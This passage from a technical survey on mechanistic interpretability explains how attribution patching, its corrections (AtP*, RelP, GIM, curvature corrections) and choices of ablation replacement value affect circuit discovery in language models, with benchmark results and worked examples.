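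A method can recover a circuit without estimating effects accurately, because it only has to rank the circuit's edges above the rest. On IOI, only six edges outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-found circuits may contain mistakes, so agreement with them is an imperfect test. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept gave better results than EAP alone.

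EAP fails when the output measure is the KL divergence between the patched model's predictions and the clean model's, which is a common choice. This divergence is zero on the clean run and can't be negative, so the clean run is a minimum where every gradient is zero. All noising estimates are therefore zero, whatever the exact effects are.

### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Kramár and colleagues proposed AtP* in 2024 to correct two reasons the gradient approximation misses components. The first is saturated attention, which hides the effect of queries and keys, as saturation did in the sigmoid example. AtP* recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the computation after them.

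The second cause is cancellation. A head may raise v directly but lower it through later components. If these two parts of its gradient nearly cancel, a small error in either can determine the score. To prevent the cancellation, AtP* also computes gradients with some of the later paths blocked.

### Noisy gradients in deep networks

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues attribute many errors to noisy gradients in deep networks. Their method, RelP, keeps the activation difference from attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for passing credit backward through a network. These coefficients treat some nonlinear parts as constants. For example, the activation function SiLU computes x × σ(x), and RelP holds σ(x) fixed. If x falls from 1 to 0, the exact change is −0.73, while the gradient estimate is −0.93 and the RelP estimate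 is −0.73. RelP is exact here only because the new value is zero, and counterfactual activations are rarely zero.

RelP approximated the effects measured by activation patching better than attribution patching did across eight models, tested on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. The improvement was largest for the residual stream and MLP outputs. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. One component with a very large effect can ruin a correlation, so the 0.006 doesn't mean that every gradient estimate was useless. Both methods take two forward passes and one backward pass.

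Because RelP's rule for attention holds the attention weights constant, it will miss how S-inhibition heads change what the name mover heads attend to.

### When attention repairs itself

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that more accurate gradients can't solve. Suppose a head attends to three tokens with attention scores of 5, 5 and 0, and copies the numbers 1, 1 and 0 from them. Its output is 0.997. Lowering the first score to 0 shifts nearly all the attention to the second token, which carries the same information, so the output falls by only 0.003. Lowering both scores to 0 reduces the output by 0.33.

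This is close to the OR game, and Edin and colleagues call it attention self-repair. If sⱼ is the attention weight on token j and gⱼ is the slope of v with respect to that weight, the slope with respect to the attention score is

sⱼ × Σ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ), summed over the other tokens k

The slope is almost zero when all the tokens with large weights have similar effects on v. Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input they tested, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset.

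GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) aims to estimate the effect of changing several attention scores together. During the backward pass, it recomputes the attention weights with a higher temperature, which makes them more even. In the example, a temperature of 2 raises the third token's weight from 0.3% to 3.9%, so comparisons with that token have more influence and the slope is no longer close to zero.

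GIM makes two other changes. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream, so removing one component's output amplifies the others, and GIM prevents this by holding the scale fixed in the backward pass. GIM also corrects double counting. For example, if a query is 4x and a key is 5x, their product at x = 3 is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting x to zero removes 180, but the gradient estimate is 360 because it counts x through both the query and the key. GIM therefore halves the gradient at each such product. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is too crude for a component that affects only the query or only the key.

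The change in temperature seems to matter least of the three. Edin and colleagues removed each change in turn and scored input tokens with the other two. On yes-or-no questions with Gemma-2-2B, a deletion score fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the temperature change, to 0.37 without the fixed scale, and to 0.09 without the halving. Removing the temperature change also made little difference in many other settings. They didn't repeat this test for circuits, where the temperature change might matter more.

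### Curvature beyond the patched component

Zhang and Wang analyse the error of attribution patching as an estimate of a component's separate effect. With δ = a′ − a, the next term in Taylor's theorem gives

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of v with respect to the component's activation. The product δᵀHδ measures how much v curves in the direction of the patch.

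This curvature depends on everything between the component and the output. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function is easy to compute, but later attention, normalisation and MLP layers also contribute. Across three models, the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and their correlation was only 0.04. Correcting estimates with local curvature alone produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Zhang and Wang conclude that AtP* and GIM fall short because they correct only local curvature, but GIM also changes the gradient in all the later layers.

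Computing the whole Hessian would be impractical, but the correction needs only its product with δ. The program computes the gradient, multiplies it by δ and differentiates the result. This takes a second backward pass, and in practice the corrected estimates took about 2.8 times as long as ordinary attribution patching.

The size of the correction also provides a reliability score:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |first-order estimate|)

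A high score means the estimate is unreliable. In the sigmoid example, the score at 5 is 0.082 / 0.033 = 2.5, far above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang recommend. At 0, the curvature is zero and so is the score, but the estimate is still two and a half times too large. So a low score shows only that v curves little near the starting point.

They tested the score on 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of them and caught 89% of those with relative errors above 50%. Of the flagged components, 36% had errors that large, compared with about 16% of all components tested. In one test on GPT-2, correcting only the components with scores above 0.1 achieved 97% of the possible improvement with 28% of the computation.

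For large patches, a single correction can overshoot. The multi-step version divides the path from a to a′ into K equal parts and recomputes the gradient and curvature at the start of each. If the curvature changes smoothly, the maximum remaining error shrinks by a factor of K². With five steps, the sigmoid estimate goes from −0.115 to −0.489, close to the exact value of −0.493.

### Results from 124 million to 9 billion parameters

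Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on five model families, from GPT-2 small with 124 million parameters to Gemma-2-9B. For the median attention head, uncorrected attribution patching was off by 4% to 7%, and one correction reduced this to about 1%. For neurons measured before their activation function, the same correction reduced the median error from about 35% to between 12% and 16%. For neurons measured after the activation function, the uncorrected error was only 4% to 6%, and the correction hardly reduced it.

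The errors were larger for the heads with the largest exact effects. The next table gives the average error on the top five, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. Integrated gradients moves one head at a time in ten steps, which took too much computation for the largest models.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrections | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
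| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

Five corrections nearly removed the error on IOI in three of the four models. A single correction more than doubled the error on Pythia-410M, where the patches were too large for one step. On factual prompts, most of the error remained even after five corrections.

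Curvature probably doesn't explain all of this remaining error. Integrated gradients along one head's path should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, yet on Pythia-410M the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. The estimates and the exact measurements may therefore have differed in some other way, such as how the program carried out the patch.

One head in GPT-2's IOI circuit had an exact effect of 0.77, the seventh largest. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.17 and ranked the head 27th, so a circuit built from the top 20 heads would have left it out. One correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, so the procedure would have flagged it.

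Zhang and Wang describe a shortcut that computes the corrections for all heads from a single Hessian-vector product, moving every head at once. But each head's share of that product also includes its interactions with the other heads. In the AND game with v = xy, the gradient already gives each player's exact noising effect of 1, but the shared correction would reduce that estimate to the Shapley value of 1/2. Correcting the heads' separate effects requires a separate product for each head.

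### Using a few exact measurements

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes the common practice of ranking edges by estimated effect and then confirming the top ones by patching or ablation. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, also use exact measurements to correct the estimates for components they don't measure. On a single prompt, the estimation errors for many components tend to have the same sign, so they measure a small, representative sample exactly and shift all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. They use the remaining exact measurements to check the components with the largest estimates.

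They tested this on MLP neurons with 256 exact measurements per layer. Compared with spending the same time checking only the largest estimates, it reduced the average error by 17% to 26% on Gemma-2-9B and by 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B. The sample has to be representative. When they based the shift on the components with the largest estimates instead, the error rose in eight of nine settings.

A component's errors can also recur across prompts. For attention heads on factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in the heads' average effects by 75% to 79%, without exact measurements on the new prompts. On IOI, the same approach increased the error by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B. An analyst should therefore check a learned correction against exact measurements on a few new prompts before applying it widely.

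### Results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

All these corrections concern individual effects, but the usual aim is to find a circuit that works as a whole. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues built, tests this on four models and four kinds of task: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. For each method, it builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. It then replaces the activations outside the circuit with counterfactual ones and computes

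faithfulness = (v(circuit) − v(∅)) / (v(full model) − v(∅))

The benchmark summarises faithfulness across circuit sizes with two metrics. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better. CPR can exceed 1 because leaving out components that lower v, such as negative name movers, can make a circuit outperform the full model. CMD is therefore the better measure of whether a circuit behaves like the full model.

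The table gives CPR on the public test set. The scores for five corrections come from Zhang and Wang and the rest from Edin and colleagues. The comparison is approximate because the two papers sometimes report different scores for the same method. On the easy science questions, for example, EAP scored 1.43 in one paper and 1.08 in the other.

| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG | Five corrections | GIM | Exact edge patching |
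|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 1.20 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.76 | 2.02 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.33 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 1.29 | 3.20 | 2.15 | 3.54 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.97 | 2.52 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, easy science | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.94 | 2.36 | – |

GIM scores highest in every row except the first, and it averages 2.13 across all the benchmark's settings, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG. But on CMD, Edin and colleagues found GIM about level with EAP-IG. The multi-step correction does better than EAP-IG on both measures in five of the table's six settings, all except IOI with Gemma-2-2B.

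Exact patching of each edge did best on GPT-2 but worse than several approximations on Qwen. It also did badly on a small model that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a known IOI circuit. The probability that an edge in the circuit scored higher than one outside it was 0.28 for exact patching, worse than random scores, and 0.71 to 0.81 for the versions of EAP and EAP-IG. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did poorly because they ran it on fewer examples, as it is slow, and because the effect of removing each edge alone may not predict the effect of removing many together.

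GIM's results support the second reason. Zhang and Wang found GIM significantly worse than plain attribution patching at estimating the effects of the top five heads in 12 of 13 comparisons. So a method can estimate separate effects poorly and still build the best circuits. GIM probably does this because it gives more credit to components that back each other up. Exact patching or the Hessian correction is better for finding out what happens when one head changes, while GIM is more suitable for choosing a set of edges to keep.

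### How much the circuits vary

Even exact patching gives different scores on different prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP estimates, it often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise to the existing variation.

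Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, 100 prompts give a standard error of 10% of the mean. But when a circuit keeps only a few of thousands of edges, many edges will have scores close to the cutoff, and a 10% error is enough to change which ones it includes.

To measure this, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Across GPT-2 small, two versions of Llama-3.2-1B and three tasks, the index averaged 0.56. It was about 0.8 when they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts instead of resampling. The Llama circuits varied more than the GPT-2 circuits.

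Changing the method's settings had an even larger effect. On Greater-Than with the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of EAP-IG averaged the scores over prompts and used mean activations as the baseline. Another took the median score and used counterfactual activations. The resulting circuits had 28 and 10 edges and shared only three (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of inputs, so neither was preferable on error rate.

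Some of the other comparisons are weaker evidence about the model's mechanism. The IOI circuits for the same Llama model had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs. With so few edges, a single different edge changes the Jaccard index a lot, and circuits that disagree with the model this often haven't captured its behaviour. Larger circuits might overlap more.

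Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also note that their measure treats all edges equally, so a circuit could have a stable core of strong edges even if its weaker edges vary between resamples. An analyst can look for such a core by reporting how often each edge appears in the circuits found on the resampled datasets.

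## Choosing the value that replaces a component

An analyst can replace a component's activation with a counterfactual activation or another value. The table compares six common choices. A(x) is the component's activation on prompt x, and E[ ] is an average over prompts.

| Ablation | Replacement | What the score measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The effect of deleting the component | Zero may be far from any value the component outputs |
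| Mean | E[A(X′)] over a set of prompts | The effect of whatever varies between those prompts | The average may be a value that no prompt produces |
| Noise | A(x + ε), with random noise ε in the embeddings of key words | The effect of blurring those words | The noisy embeddings match no real words |
| Resample | A(X′) for a random prompt X′ from the same task | The effect of responding to the wrong prompt | The value carries the other prompt's information |
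| Counterfactual | A(x′) for a prompt x′ that differs from x in a chosen way | The effect of that difference | Whatever the two prompts share gets no score |
| Optimal | The constant a* that does the least damage | The damage that even the best constant leaves | The constant comes from training, so the component may never output it |

### A head that writes the same thing on every prompt

Suppose an attention head outputs a number between 9.9 and 10.1 on every IOI prompt, averaging 10, which might signal that the next word should be a name. Suppose also that each unit of output adds 0.2 to the log-probability of the right name. Zero ablation then lowers the log-probability by about 2, making the right name about seven times less likely, so the head looks vital. Mean ablation changes the log-probability by at most 0.02, so the head looks irrelevant.

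Both results are correct. The model needs the 10, but it doesn't need a head to compute it for each prompt. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) uses this distinction to shrink models. Zero ablation is equivalent to deleting a component, and mean ablation to replacing it with a fixed bias term, which takes far fewer parameters. Someone compressing the model in this example could delete the head as long as they added the 10 back.

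*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes an example in a Tracr model, a tiny transformer that a compiler builds from a known program. At each position, this program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection in the model carries only the position numbers, which are the same for every input. The circuit must include this connection under zero ablation, which erases the position numbers, but can omit it under resampling, which leaves them unchanged.

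Earlier researchers had counted this connection as part of the true circuit, so three search algorithms that used or approximated resampling seemed to fail when they left it out. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to score connections instead of whole components, and found that all three perfectly recovered the circuit needed under resampling.

They conclude that the replacement value is part of the task's definition. They would use zero ablation to study how GPT-2 predicts that the next word should be a name, and mean ablation to study how it produces the right name, given that it will output one.

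Another weakness of zero is that, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral value for the model. The head never outputs anything below 9.9, so the later layers were never trained to handle a zero. In a real model, part of the damage could come from the unusual value rather than the missing signal, though the invented example doesn't show this.

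### Averages and borrowed activations

Mean ablation can also insert a value that the component never outputs. Suppose a head outputs +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, and a later layer squares this number, so that v is always 1. The average is 0, so mean ablation lowers v to 0. This makes the head look important, even though only its sign varies and the sign doesn't affect v. Resampling gives the right answer here, because v stays at 1 whichever value the analyst draws.

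Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, also found that a mean can leak information about the prompt. Analysts often compute a separate average for each token position, but IOI prompts differ in length. If only one prompt reaches the last position, the average there is that prompt's own activation, so the ablation changes nothing. Li and Janson therefore pooled all positions beyond the shortest prompt's length.

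Resampling removes one prompt's information by inserting another's, which can push the model toward a wrong answer. Li and Janson imagine a classifier that uses a single component to tell two inputs apart. Without that component's information, its best prediction would give each label a probability of 50%. Inserting the other input's activation instead makes it give the wrong label a probability of 100%.

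Miller and colleagues found that accuracy depended on the replacement value when they tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced every component's activation with its mean, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. When they resampled, using activations from a prompt about an athlete who played a different sport, accuracy was 0%. The circuit alone also scored 0% with resampling, but did far better with means. The original researchers wanted to find where recall happens and did not claim to have the full circuit, so these results don't refute their work.

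The damage from resampling also depends on how similar the prompts are. Li and Janson found it relatively low on Greater-Than, where every prompt has the same template, and relatively high on IOI, where two random prompts can differ at nearly every position.

### Gaussian noise and matched swaps

In early work on where models store facts, researchers added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower", which made the answer "Paris" less likely. They then restored clean activations to see which ones brought the answer back. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared adding noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as "The Colosseum".

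One comparison of noise and swaps used 145 pairs of factual prompts and restored several neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at a time. Noise produced a clear peak in the middle layers, two to five times as high as the peak with swaps. A researcher using noise would therefore be much more confident about where the model recalls facts. On some arithmetic tasks with GPT-J, however, swaps gave the sharper result.

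The IOI circuit can help show whether replacing a name or adding noise is more trustworthy, because its heads can be checked to see if they still work normally. On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When the second "John" was replaced with "Mary", they behaved the same way with the two names' roles reversed. When noise was added, they split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered the whole logit difference after the name replacement but only half of it after noise. Noise evidently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information.

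Zhang and Nanda also showed that probability is a poor output measure for finding components that hurt performance. After the swap, the correct name's probability averaged 0.03, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which required a negative head to score below −0.027. One of the two negative name movers scored −0.022, so they missed it. They detected both heads using the logit difference, which has no such floor.

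The choice of measure also affected the results on the factual prompts. With swaps, the MLP effects at the subject's last token were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference.

These experiments covered only denoising, in models of up to six billion parameters. The main recommendations drawn from them have since become standard practice. In the 2025 benchmark MIB, Mueller and colleagues use matched counterfactual prompts and the logit difference, and they fix the prompt pairs so that everyone tests the same contrast.

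### Six choices and one circuit

Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation experiment on a circuit:

- the size of the parts, such as layers, heads or neurons
- whether to replace a part's whole output, a single edge or a whole path from input to output
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- the direction, which is either noising or denoising
- whether to replace the circuit or everything outside it

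Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices about how to test a circuit. They then varied the test behind the best-known result, Wang and colleagues' finding that the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit is 87% faithful. Wang and colleagues had kept the outputs of the circuit's heads only at the token positions the circuit specifies, and had replaced all other head outputs with mean values.

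| Change to the test | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Replace edges instead of whole outputs | Higher |
| Resample instead of using means | Lower |
| Stop distinguishing between token positions | Lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the means | Higher |
| Use only prompts that name the subject first | Higher than with the recipient first |
| Average each prompt's percentage instead of dividing the two averages | Higher |

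When the circuit was defined by edges and specific token positions, the median score was well above 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's. This worries Miller and colleagues because Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and positions, so this version fits that hypothesis best. They suggest that researchers who had seen such scores might have chosen different edges.

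Faithfulness also varied widely between prompts, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores this extreme can occur when the full model barely prefers either name, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. They are a reason not to average percentages, but scores for the middle half of the prompts also varied widely. The average can therefore be near 100% even when the circuit and the model behave differently on many prompts.

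A circuit for completing Python docstrings was similarly sensitive. When Miller and colleagues replaced edges, it scored much higher with means than with resampling.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information that the component provided. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement itself. The replacement may make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or it may conflict with what other components provide. Only deletion shows how much the model depends on the component's information.

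Their method, optimal ablation, chooses the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[KL(M(X) ‖ M(X, a))]

M(X) is the full model's prediction, M(X, a) is its prediction with the component set to a, and KL is the divergence between them. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

No replacement that ignores the prompt can have a lower expected loss than a*. If the replacement is random, its expected loss is an average of the losses from the constants it might take, which can't be lower than the smallest of those losses. Zero, mean and resample ablation all ignore the prompt, so any damage they do beyond that of a* is spoofing. In the example with +1 and −1, either value works as a*, and the damage is zero. The mean is guaranteed to be the best constant only in special cases,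 such as when the output is linear in the activation and the loss is the squared error.

The next table gives results for the 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small on the IOI task.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
| Optimal loss as a share of this loss, median component | 11% | 33% | 18% | 89% | 100% |
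| Rank correlation with counterfactual scores | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.91 |

So for a typical component, most of the measured damage from zero, mean or resample ablation was spoofing. Counterfactual ablation did only slightly more damage than the optimal constant for the median component, but more than eight times as much on average across all components, so a minority of components must account for most of the gap.

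Optimal ablation also makes small circuits look better. With 1,000 edges on IOI, the best circuits found with it had 32% lower loss than those found with counterfactual ablation, and 88% lower than those found with resampling. The method optimises for low loss, so this alone doesn't show that its circuits are more accurate.

Li and Janson's better argument for optimal ablation compares circuits that researchers built by hand with circuits found by automatic search. Under optimal ablation, the best IOI circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss than the manual one. Under the other methods, automatic search found circuits with fewer edges and 84% to 85% lower loss. If the manual circuit is roughly right, it should score well under a good measure, and it did so only under optimal ablation.

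They also used a learned constant in place of Gaussian noise to trace factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Restoring the best window of five attention layers at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, against 20.2% with noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7%, against 7.0% with noise. The learned constant therefore localised recall more sharply, but nobody knows the true locations, so its results may not be more accurate.

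Optimal ablation can still mislead the model if every possible constant carries some information. Like mean ablation, it gives almost no credit to a head with a constant output. The best constants also depend on which other components are missing, so an algorithm that tests thousands of candidate circuits would have to refit the constants for each one. Mueller and colleagues found optimal ablation too slow for larger models.

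A simplified version of the optimal-constant method, which fits the constants before the circuit search begins, was tested on the smaller models. For IOI circuits that edge attribution patching found in GPT-2 small, the circuit-model distance was 0.03 with counterfactual activations, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. The test itself used counterfactual activations, which gave them an advantage. On the small model with a known circuit, where the test depends only on which edges the method ranks highly, means scored 0.78 and optimal constants 0.77, slightly better than the 0.73 for counterfactual activations.

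### How much the choice matters now

The scores of well-known circuits still depend on the replacement. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight circuits with three kinds of ablation. The table gives faithfulness relative to an empty circuit, which is a different scale from the original 87%. Edge Pruning uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep.

| Task and circuit | Size | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
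|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, manual | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| IOI, ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
| IOI, EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Docstring, manual | 8 heads | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Docstring, ACDC | 129 edges | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |
| Docstring, ACDC | 52 edges | 0.990 | 0.866 | 0.898 |
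| Docstring, EAP-IG | 500 edges | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

The manual docstring circuit scored highest of the four with mean replacement values and lowest with resampled ones, so the choice of value can reverse the ranking of circuits. On IOI, the score changed least for the largest circuit, which keeps a fifth of the network's edges.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models. It finds small circuits using counterfactual activations as replacements, and some of these circuits fail completely when mean activations are used instead. With means, docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B had an accuracy of 0.92. The circuits that still worked after the switch generally included most of the network. The choice of replacement probably matters more when the analyst replaces more of the model.

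Zhang, Geng and colleagues also show that a circuit can have a low loss even when parts are missing. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. With optimal ablation, the manual circuit reproduced nearly all of the model's correct choices but only 10% of its errors. With resampling, it reproduced 41% of the errors, but it also got 9% of the other prompts wrong.

Adding heads helped much more than changing the replacement value. A separate test with mean ablation restored 63 combinations of head and token position that the manual circuit leaves out. The expanded circuit reproduced 75% of the model's errors, up from 14%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41% of the errors. The original circuit therefore left out heads that help cause the model's mistakes, and a constant replacement can't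 supply what those heads compute from each prompt.

Some findings don't depend on the replacement value. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that learns from examples in its prompt to give sums that are one too high. Ablating a few heads cut its accuracy on this task to 0% and restored ordinary addition to 100%, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or an activation specific to the example. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks backup heads in the IOI circuit, and its ranking was stable under zero, mean, resample and Gaussian replacement. Both studies replace only a few heads, whereas tests of a small circuit replace most of the model.

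Mean ablation remains common despite its faults. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses it to measure faithfulness. The paper also uses it to measure completeness, by ablating the circuit itself and checking whether the behaviour disappears. A stricter standard would require the behaviour to stay the same when any supposedly irrelevant part is replaced with any value it takes on the training data. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that this standard was much harder to satisfy, and still relies on means. Passing a mean-ablation test is therefore weaker evidence that the rest of the model is irrelevant.

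### The comparison with tabular baselines

The dispute over replacement values resembles the one over how to fill in absent features in tabular data. Zero and mean ablation correspond to a fixed baseline row, and resampling corresponds to the marginal rule, which takes values from random rows. The conditional rule, which takes only values that fit the features still present, has no useful equivalent inside a network. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer nearly determine any one neuron's value, so a replacement that fits them would be almost identical to the original activation and the ablation would remove almost nothing.

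Retraining is also less attractive for components than for masked text. A model trained with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training, learns to treat zero as missing information. Li and Janson expect such a model to spread each computation over many components so that it still works when some are zeroed, which would make the components harder to tell apart.

Matched prompts let the analyst of a language model read the contrast being tested, which is hard to tell from activation vectors alone. For example, the analyst can change the second "John" in a prompt to "Mary" and run the model on the new prompt to get a replacement activation for every component. Each replacement is then a value that the component really produces, although mixing activations from two prompts can still put the model in an unusual state.

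Taking the replacement value from a paired prompt works only if a suitable pair exists. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts every later token, so patching by position would put the activation for "a" where the activation for "city" belongs. Changing the order of two sentences or misspelling a word causes similar problems.

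For such tasks, an analyst can use mean, resample or optimal ablation and check whether the conclusion holds when the method changes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation for this reason. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) keeps the set of heads fixed and reports the effects of removing them and of patching them in both directions, without assuming that one circuit is correct for every replacement.

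## Testing whether a patched model leaves its normal range

Even if a replacement activation comes from a real prompt, patching it in can put the model in a state that no prompt produces. The same problem occurs when an explanation method for tabular data combines "male" from one row with "pregnant" from another. Anyone can see that such a row is impossible, but an impossible combination of activations is hard to recognize from the numbers alone. The analyst therefore needs a separate test of whether a patch worked through computations that the model normally uses.

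### Two natural activations, one unnatural mixture

Suppose the activations of two neurons, plotted as a point, always lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. One prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Patching the first neuron's value from the first prompt into a run on the second gives (1, 1). This point is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the origin, so it is outside the normal range even though each neuron's value occurs in normal runs.

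*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to show that patching individual neurons will eventually produce unnatural activations for almost any shape of the natural region. The paper proves that the only convex exception is a box with sides parallel to the axes, where each neuron's range is the same regardless of the other neurons' values. Real activations are unlikely to fill such a box, because neurons in the same layer are strongly correlated. Patching a whole layer's output at one token position avoids the problem at that position, but later layers still combine the patched output with activations from the other prompt.

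Grant and colleagues measured the shift for three methods in language models with seven or eight billion parameters:

- Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two kinds of prompt to an activation. They tested it on 100 contexts in every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
- A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features. They compared 2,000 reconstructions from layer 25 of the same model with natural activations.
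- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction such that copying only the part of an activation along it changes the model's answer as intended. They tested 1,000 activations patched with a version that also learns how many directions to copy.

Grant and colleagues mainly used the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the points in one set must move to match another set. With all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid. For autoencoders, some shift is unsurprising because the reconstructions are approximate.

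### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call the shift harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect later layers. For example, if the next layer uses only h₁ − h₂, adding 5 to both neurons produces an unnatural activation but has no effect. In general, a change d is harmless to a layer with weights W if Wd = 0, because then W(h + d) = Wh.

A shift is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning neurons or directions that are inactive on natural inputs but can affect the output. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit that has three ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. The circuit predicts class A if the units' total is positive and class B otherwise. The patch adds the average A activation minus the average B activation to each B input.

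| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch changes the model's prediction from B to A on both B inputs. The second input gets its score from unit 1, as a natural A input does, but the first gets its whole score from unit 3, which no natural input activates. An analyst who looked only at the predictions would judge the patch equally successful on both.

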